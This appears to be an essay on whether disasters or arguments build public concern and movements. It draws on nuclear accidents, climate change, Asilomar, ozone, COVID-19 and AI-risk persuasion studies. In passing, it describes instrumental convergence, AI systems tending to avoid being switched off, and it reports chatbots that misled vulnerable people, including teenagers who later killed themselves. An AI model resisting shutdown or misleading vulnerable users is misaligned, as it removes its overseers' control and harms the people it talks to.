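*Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident* (1983), by Walsh and his colleague Rex Warland, compared members of the protest groups with other residents of the area. Only 5% of residents had no view on whether the plant should reopen, but 87% of those who opposed reopening it belonged to no organised effort to stop it. Among supporters, 98% took no part in campaigning for it.

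The economist Mancur Olson argued that people rarely join a campaign whose success would benefit everyone, because they can enjoy the result without taking part. He called such people free riders. Walsh and Warland tested his theory and confirmed that free riding was extremely common, but they found that Olson's explanation fitted only about a quarter of the people who didn't take part. A slightly larger share hadn't known there was a group to join.

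A participation rate of 13% is still very high. Only about one in a thousand Americans who wanted a world government in the late 1940s joined the main organisation campaigning for one. Residents near Three Mile Island had a personal stake, and there was probably a meeting within a few miles of their homes. Most people worried about transformative AI have neither, so the 13% rate is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

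Before the accident, the activists were also more involved in politics than their neighbours, and more likely to be liberal and to dislike nuclear power. This suggests that the accident mainly activated people who were already inclined to protest. But *Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) compared four of the local groups and found that two recruited mostly through networks that existed before the accident, while the other two brought people together through their grievance over it. A shock can therefore recruit people whom an existing movement would not have reached, though in this case it did so in only some communities.

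Outside help made it easier to start a group. A founder of the Clamshell Alliance spoke in Pennsylvania after the accident. Williams and Payne (1985) note in *Emergence of interest groups on hazardous waste siting* that new local groups often borrow their tactics, information and description of the problem from national organisations. They add that a ready-made protest ideology and people with free time make a group possible but do not guarantee one. They also cite an older theory that movements with broad, vague aims grow and shrink quickly, while those with a narrow aim grow slowly and last longer.

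The movement changed the law less than its growth might suggest. In May 1979 the Pennsylvania Senate voted 48 to 1 for a moratorium on building and operating nuclear plants, but the bill then went to a state House committee whose chairman, Three Mile Island Alert complained, was strongly pro-nuclear. In June the US House of Representatives rejected, by 235 votes to 147, a proposal to refuse licences to plants in states with no evacuation plan. Reactor construction did slow in the 1980s, but *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* attributes this mostly to economic trends and to rules from before the accident. It argues that the industry's own safety programme achieved more than the reform of the federal regulator, because company engineers understood the reactors better. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985.

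### One accident, four countries

Three Mile Island was a single accident in a country that already had a movement, so it can't show what would have happened without that movement. The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 is more useful because it alarmed many countries in the same week. If grievances alone drive protest, neighbouring countries should have reacted similarly.

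Koopmans and Duyvendak counted anti-nuclear protests in West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands from 1975 to 1989, using one national newspaper from each country. After the Chernobyl explosion, protests surged in West Germany. Switzerland had only a few more protests than before, but some were large. In France, the number of protests rose slightly, but total attendance hardly rose. In the Netherlands, nothing changed, and the few rallies drew a few dozen people each.

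Differences in radiation don't explain this well. Germany and Switzerland received more on average than France and the Netherlands, but nobody knew that in the first weeks, when a change in the wind could contaminate a new region overnight. Radiation in parts of France reached up to 400 times the normal level. Large crowds demonstrated at Brokdorf in northern Germany, where little fallout had landed. At one bridge over the Rhine, German officials told children not to play on the grass and people didn't eat the lettuces, while French officials across the river declared the lettuces harmless.

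The state of each country's movement explains more. Less than a month before Chernobyl, 80,000 Germans had demonstrated against a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. They had organisers, a target and the support of the main opposition party. The French movement had nearly collapsed after the Socialists took office in 1981, and every large party still supported nuclear power. The Dutch movement had mostly dispersed after losing a campaign in 1981. A plan for two new reactors might have revived it, but an election was due and the government quickly postponed the plan, leaving people with nothing specific to protest against.

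Koopmans and Duyvendak compare eight countries between 1978 and 1987 and argue that a movement's success shapes public opinion. In France, where the government built everything it had planned, opponents of nuclear power went from 2 points ahead to 3 behind. In Italy, which ended up with no nuclear power, opponents went from 24 points behind to 46 ahead. They suggest that people stop seeing something as a problem once they can't change it.

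This part of the argument is weaker. Italy decided to give up nuclear power only after a referendum in November 1987, so the change in opinion there probably came before the success and helped cause it. With eight countries and two dates, it is hard to tell which came first elsewhere. Denmark is a clearer example of acting without an accident, because its parliament dropped nuclear power from its energy plans in 1985, a year before Chernobyl.

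### Climate change and the summer of 1988

Global warming happens over decades, unlike a nuclear accident, and scientists had been warning about it for years before many people listened. By the end of the 1970s, most climate scientists expected warming but thought it would become evident only around 2000, according to Spencer Weart's history of the subject, published by the American Institute of Physics. In 1981, 38% of American adults said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect. In a 1982 poll, only one in eight was greatly concerned about it.

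The NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee on 23 June 1988 that he was 99% confident that the warming of recent years was not a natural variation. He spoke during a severe drought, on a day of record heat in Washington, and newspapers across the country put his testimony on their front pages. By 1990 most Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect.

Hansen had given senators a similar warning in November 1987, and few journalists had reported it. The science had advanced only a little in the seven months between the two hearings, so the weather probably explains most of the difference in coverage. A single hot summer was poor evidence of a global trend, but it let people connect an abstract claim with the dead lawn outside. They would not have made that connection without the scientists.

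The polls are too sparse to show how much of the rise in awareness came from that summer. *Twenty Years of Public Opinion about Global Warming* (Nisbet and Myers, 2007) collects hundreds of questions from more than 70 surveys, but it begins in the late 1980s, when pollsters became interested in the subject. It is therefore much more useful for describing what followed 1988 than for comparing it with what came before. Awareness was already rising between 1982 and 1986, so some of the later increase would probably have happened even if the summer had been cool.

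Greater awareness did not quickly lead to a mass movement. The American Institute of Physics describes how the subject became part of a bitter argument over the cost of regulation, in which corporations and conservatives spent large sums to spread doubt. More than 300,000 people marched in New York for action on climate change in 2014, 26 years after Hansen's testimony. By then there had been many more hot summers and a generation of organising.

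### Acting before any visible harm

Scientists have sometimes dealt with a danger before the public knew about it. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. One of them, Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. A colleague called him in 1971 to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

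In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers around the world to hold off on the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Nobody had fallen ill from the experiments by then, and there are no known cases since.

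Public controversy followed the scientists' decision. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents examined it. The city had learned from the biologists' own caution that there was something to worry about.

Efforts to protect the ozone layer began in a similar way. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would slowly destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Although nobody could yet measure any loss, many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, seven years after the ban.

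Both cases are among Grace's examples. They are good evidence that people can respond to an argument, but neither required much of the people involved. A few hundred laboratories used recombinant DNA, most depended on government grants, and the pause delayed their work by only a few months. Manufacturers could replace CFCs in spray cans with other gases, some of them cheaper, or with a pump.

Refrigerators, air conditioners and plastic foam also used CFCs and threatened the ozone layer, but replacing CFCs in these products was harder. Governments did little about them after 1978, and world CFC production was rising again by the early 1980s. They agreed on large cuts only in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. So people acted on the argument where it was cheap to do so and delayed elsewhere. The hole may not have been the only reason governments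 eventually acted, since chemical companies were also making progress on substitutes. Some negotiators later said they had deliberately set the hole aside because scientists had not yet proved what caused it.

No mass movement led the way in either case, though environmental groups did press for the ban on CFC sprays. Specialists would find it much harder to arrange a slowdown in the development of transformative AI. The leading companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars, they compete with one another and with China, and their product has no available substitute. Some smaller precautions, such as testing a model in a properly sealed system, look more like the biologists' rules.

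### COVID-19

A visible disaster is not enough to make governments prepare. Experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, and everyone knew about COVID-19 when it came, yet governments are still not well prepared for another.

In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic. Congress never provided anything close to that amount. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers had estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, the plan would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of another such pandemic by less than half a percentage point.

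Some things did improve. Many countries now test sewage for viruses, and drug companies learned to make vaccines far more quickly. In May 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on pandemics, but they postponed its most disputed part, which covers how countries would share samples of new diseases and the resulting vaccines. The United States had already announced it was leaving the organisation.

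The pandemic also turned some people against public health measures. By the autumn of 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws limiting the powers of health officials. Many voters remembered school closures and compulsory masks as the harm, and they organised to prevent their return. An AI disaster could have the same effect if people remember the accident less vividly than an emergency shutdown of services they relied on.

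### The cases side by side

| Case | Early claim or warning | Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Flights from 1903, with few witnesses | Public flights, 1908 | Widespread disbelief | Disbelief ended within weeks |
| IVF | Critics in the early 1970s | First birth, 1978 | Most Americans thought it against God's will (1969) | More than half would use it if they needed to (1978) |
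| Human cloning | Debate from the 1960s | Dolly the sheep, 1997 | Most Americans opposed (1993) | About nine in ten opposed |
| Nuclear power, United States | Mass arrests at Seabrook, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | 60% for new plants, 30% against | 45% on each side, and many new local groups |
| Nuclear power, West Germany | Large protests from 1975 | Chernobyl, 1986 | A march of 80,000 that spring | A surge in protests |
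| Nuclear power, Netherlands | A campaign that failed in 1981 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Little protest | Little protest |
| Climate change | Scientists' warnings by the 1970s | Heat and Hansen's testimony, 1988 | 38% of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect (1981) | Most had heard of it by 1990, but large marches came decades later |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' letter, 1974 | None | Concern among a few specialists | A pause, then official rules in 1976 |
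| Ozone layer | Calculations by two chemists, 1974 | Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | US ban on most CFC sprays (1978) | International cuts agreed in 1987 |
| Pandemics | Decades of expert warnings | COVID-19, 2020 | Little preparation | Some new tools, and weaker powers for health officials in many states |

Counting the table's rows would not show how often events work, because the table mixes belief, approval, membership and law, and a case can do well by one measure and badly by another. For example, awareness of climate change grew a great deal, but for a long time few people marched. The choice of cases is also a problem.

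### The shocks nobody remembers

People who write about movements usually start with movements that grew, then look back for the events that set them off. This approach leaves out shocks that recruited nobody.

Studying only the large movements cannot show whether shocks help to produce them, because that also depends on how often a shock occurred and no movement followed. Suppose people might have organised against 200 dangers over some period, 20 of those dangers led to a large movement, and 10 of the 20 movements followed a shock. If shocks occurred in 40 of the 200 cases, 25% of the dangers with a shock led to a movement, compared with 6% of those without one. If shocks occurred in 100 cases, the figure is 10% with or without a shock, so the shocks made no difference. A historian who studied only the 20 movements would find in both cases that half of them followed a shock, and may well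 conclude that shocks are powerful.

Several earlier nuclear accidents, now forgotten, caused nothing like the reaction to Three Mile Island, where nobody died at the time. In January 1961 an experimental army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed three men. In 1966 part of the fuel melted in a reactor near Detroit. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation with a candle, and the fire disabled many of the safety systems.

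*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* suggests that timing explains some of the difference. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. There was little other news that week, and the accident took up 40% of evening television news. A national movement also already had people ready to explain what had happened. The movement may therefore have contributed as much to the accident's fame as it gained from it in growth. A study that begins with famous accidents can't separate these effects.

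The solution is to start from a list of events, or of places at risk, and record what followed in each case, even if nothing did. Koopmans and Duyvendak did something close to this with Chernobyl. They counted protests in four countries, so their data include the Dutch who did not protest. But they studied only a very large disaster, so we learn little from their work about how often smaller ones go unnoticed.

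Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet applied the same idea to places in *Putting Social Movements in Their Place* (2012). Without first checking whether anyone had objected, they picked 20 American communities where companies had proposed a potentially dangerous energy project, such as a terminal for liquefied gas. They found very little organised protest, far less than a reader of the usual studies would expect. Protest is probably more common after accidents, since an accident provokes people more than a proposal does.

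Thomas Birkland, who studies focusing events, compared responses to different kinds of disaster in his book *After Disaster* (1997). After big earthquakes, Congress discussed how to reduce the damage from the next one, because a community of scientists and engineers was pressing for it. After hurricanes, which were more frequent and often very destructive, Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. There was no comparable group of specialists with a programme for hurricanes, and repeated storms did not create one.

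## Can argument raise awareness before anything has happened?

People who hear or read an argument that AI could wipe out humanity usually rate the danger higher immediately afterwards. Researchers have found this among a lecture audience, readers of news articles and paid survey participants, though AI specialists seem harder to persuade. Researchers have rarely checked weeks later whether the change lasted, so it is hard to say how much argument alone can do.

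### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face break-in, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the book with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took audience questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections, asking for example whether models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

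*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to the same questions before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority started at 93%, so it had little room to rise, but the share who agreed strongly went from 73% to 85%.

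Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same probability both times. Those who knew least about the subject were the most likely to raise theirs.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

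(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.) The pattern makes sense, because someone who already knows an argument has less to learn from hearing it again. But if such arguments had a large and lasting effect, one would expect the people who had heard a great deal about the risk to arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they did not. The newcomers may already have been unusually worried, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title.

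That choice is the main reason not to generalise from the result. The audience started at around 50%, while the median AI researcher gave 5% to a similar question in 2023. There was also no control group, so nobody can say how many people would have changed their answers without hearing the talk. Some may have wanted to please a speaker they had just listened to for an hour, though their answers were anonymous. The speaker, Soares, was also one of the two researchers. The survey did not follow anyone up later.

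### Articles, videos and headlines

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction, ran a similar test in December 2022. It had 500 American and Dutch participants, in ten groups of 50, read an article or watch a video about the danger of AI. On average, their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction. A few minutes after the article or video, 40% moved AI up their list or added it for the first time, while the other 60% did not.

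In April 2023 Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Its *AI X-risk in the News* reports that the average estimate rose by 11 points after an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, but only about 4 after a Fox News article. Participants trusted Fox News less than the other outlets, which may explain part of the difference. With 50 people per item, chance may explain much of the rest. Neither study had a control group, and people who answer the same question twice within minutes can easily guess what the researchers hope to see.

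Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a much better test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes three experiments they conducted in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. On a five-point scale, those who read about the threat to humanity rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by one point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

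Argument probably raises concern, but a few headlines raise it only slightly. Longer or more vivid material may do better. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, and the stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than those that gave statistics. Campaigners can apply this finding to scams or to chatbots that mislead vulnerable people, but it is harder to apply to transformative AI because any victims they describe would have to be invented for now.

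Some of the most impressive figures come from the weakest method, which is asking people whether they have changed their minds. Wilson reports that 79% of respondents said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after a three-minute presentation. Asking people what they think before and after is more reliable, because many will say out of politeness that they have changed their minds.

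### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If warnings about extinction make people care less about biased software or faked videos, raising awareness of transformative AI has a downside.

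Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments partly to test whether reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. Participants thought present harms much more likely than extinction, whichever headlines they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall, there was no consistent sign of distraction.

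This evidence concerns individual readers and, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if readers can easily worry about two things at once, a ministry with the money for one new team would have trouble paying for two.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners also disagree about whether extinction is the right topic. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Of the six themes, jobs did best, children came second and extinction came last.

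Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. Its method can only rank messages against one another, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have made people more concerned. The result is consistent with the experiments in which extinction warnings had an effect.

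They conclude that campaigners should mobilise people over everyday harms, which would create political demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. It is uncertain whether that demand would lead to such rules, because someone who contacts a legislator about jobs may be satisfied with retraining and unemployment benefits, neither of which makes an AI system safer. But people do seem to respond to harms they can picture. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement of 2023 and the other big warnings, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported that teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

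### Experts are harder to persuade

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly gave AI specialists one of four readings. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI, used as a baseline. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 of the 111 participants reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

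Before the readings, 63% of the specialists had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things along the way, such as avoiding being switched off. Those who knew such terms were more worried, and Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the literature, but worried people may also read more of it. One participant objected that the text extended a line on a graph into the future, saying that no scientist should do this. More reading is unlikely to persuade someone who rejects that kind of evidence altogether.

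The experts at Harvard didn't raise their estimates either, though there were only ten of them. Bengio likewise ignored the warnings he read before ChatGPT. Argument seems to work best on people who have not yet formed a view.

### Showing people what AI can do

If systems persuade experts better than texts do, campaigners might achieve more by demonstrating AI than by describing it. Several groups have tried this. CivAI, a non-profit that gives live software demonstrations, says this kind of evidence is "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible". Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a session in Sacramento where CivAI's founders showed legislative staff how criminals could use AI for fraud and disinformation. Its headline quotes a description of the session as "a wake-up call". In Washington, the Center for AI Policy invited research groups from 14 universities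 to show members of Congress and their staff the risks of recent systems.

None of these organisations seems to have published measurements of its audience's beliefs before and after. No experiment appears to have directly compared a live demonstration with a description of the same ability, either. Researchers could run one simply by randomly assigning a few hundred officials either to watch an AI agent break into a test computer or to read an account of it, then questioning both groups a month later.

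In the closest existing study, *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had some of 1,041 British adults of working age use generative AI. However, using it didn't make them feel more at risk, and it gave them a more positive attitude to the technology. They were using a helpful tool themselves, though, and a demonstration of fraud might have had the opposite effect, since what people learn from a demonstration probably depends on what the demonstrator chooses to show.

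### *The Day After*

The largest test of whether a story can alarm the public came on 20 November 1983, when the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million. The broadcast reached 46% of all homes with a television and 62% of those that had one switched on.

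Researchers knew the broadcast date of *The Day After* in advance, so they could question people beforehand, which hardly anyone managed to do with ChatGPT. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening it aired. Many people had expected a compelling attack on the arms race that could shift public attitudes significantly, but most studies of this kind did not find that viewers turned against nuclear weapons.

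Some researchers did find an effect. Students who watched the film felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards than before. Over the same period, 316 students who had not seen it became more favourable to nuclear warfare, perhaps because the publicity made them think about the subject without seeing the burned bodies. For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking how prominent nuclear war was in people's thoughts and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent one. Schofield and Pavelchak thought that news reports about opinion polls had given the wrong impression of the film's effect, and their data lend some support to the idea that it changed its viewers.

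Powell found that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982, was already declining when the film appeared, and didn't rise again despite the enormous attention the film received. The film could make people think about a nuclear war and dread it without making them expect one. A film about transformative AI that worked in the same way would do little to raise awareness.

The film's most important viewer was President Reagan, who saw it at Camp David before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, argues that the film and other events that autumn led him to reverse his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. But in the same diary entry, which Mental Floss quotes at greater length, Reagan wrote that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear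 war, which was compatible with his existing policy. The other events included the Soviet Union shooting down a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack, so it is impossible to work out how much the film contributed.

The comparison with AI also overstates what argument can do before anything has happened. Trippenbach and colleagues note that Americans in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. The film dramatised a weapon they already knew existed.

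### Three texts without an event

In 2025, three warnings about very powerful AI reached large audiences, though no accident or single new milestone had prompted them. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, came out in April. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September and became a bestseller. A public letter against developing superintelligence appeared in October and gathered over 100,000 signatures within weeks.

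Their effect on public opinion is much harder to establish than their reach. Trippenbach and colleagues think that *AI 2027* won only short-lived media attention. They ran their message test about five weeks after the book came out, and the extinction message still ranked last. But most of the people in their sample had probably not read the book, so the result is weak evidence about how it affects its readers.

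The best available clue comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which since 2022 has asked a few hundred Americans at a time to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. The question does not mention AI. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share who named AI, robots or computers.

| Survey | Share who named AI |
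|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026, after the summer's incidents | 34% |

This question comes closer to measuring awareness than most, because people who have never considered the possibility are unlikely to think of it on the spot. All three texts appeared in the twenty months between the third and fourth surveys, when the share rose by 9 points. With samples of about 300, chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But AI systems also improved a great deal in that period, and the stories about chatbots and suicide appeared then too. Even if the three texts caused the whole rise, they changed the answers of fewer than one American in ten. The next survey, taken after the break-in and Coxon's resignation, showed a rise of about the same size in roughly half the time.

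The levels are less trustworthy than the trend. The participants came from Prolific, whose members are more educated and more liberal than Americans in general. The group also warns that some participants didn't take the questions seriously and that the 34% means little on its own.

A text can also matter by reaching a few people with power, an effect that a survey of 300 people would not detect. The clearest example is Greg Casar, the Texas congressman whom the book reportedly convinced before the break-in. When other members of Congress were asking basic questions that September, he already had an opinion. The account is second-hand, and thezvi, who gives it, shares the concerns in the book and so had reason to like the story. No one knows how many legislators received the book and never opened it.

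### Prepared, or crying wolf?

The case for persuading people early is that they interpret events through what they already believe. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any AI disaster people survive will involve a fairly weak system, so its connection with superintelligence won't be obvious. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to design a virus. AI companies might reply that the real danger is bad people, and that the world needs more powerful AI to develop vaccines. Only people already worried about superintelligence would be likely to treat the attack as a reason to stop building it.

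The website's main precedent is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, and the shock gave them an opportunity. This supports the claim that people with a plan can decide what a crisis leads to, but it doesn't prove that the plan will be a good one.

The opposite worry is that early alarm will damage the credibility of the people who raise it. After the extinction statement of May 2023, some people who shared its concerns feared that it had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was still twenty years away, the public would hear about extinction for years while experiencing mostly useful products and some lesser harms. By 2028 the panic of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had risked their reputations on it would be embarrassed, and harder to persuade again as the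 real danger approached. Others replied that AI would keep producing impressive and unsettling results, so people wouldn't think the issue had gone away. The first group answered that a technology can be impressive and still seem harmless, especially to people who benefit from it.

So far events have favoured the optimists. The share of Americans who named AI as an extinction risk nearly tripled between April 2023 and 2026, and the signatories of the 2023 statement didn't lose their credibility. But this was an easy test, because AI improved quickly and its failures made the news. The warning about credibility applies to a long period without visible progress or failures, and there hasn't been one since ChatGPT was released.

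The value of early persuasion also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a campaign convinces 1,000 officials, and a fifth of those still convinced lose interest each year. About 510 would be ready to act if an incident came after three years, but only about 110 if it came after ten. If the yearly loss were 5%, about 600 would remain after ten years. Nobody knows which rate is more realistic, because the studies of persuasion about AI measured opinions within minutes of the attempt to persuade. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research, on topics other than AI, in which about half of such effects persisted.

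Campaigners can limit the credibility they lose from a false alarm by being careful about dates. Someone who says that dangerous AI might arrive in five years or in thirty hasn't been proven wrong if five years pass without it, though the message is less urgent and probably makes a worse headline. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim with no date, whereas *AI 2027* has a year in its title. Kokotajlo has already moved his forecast later and then earlier again, and if 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, his critics are unlikely to remember how uncertain he said he was.
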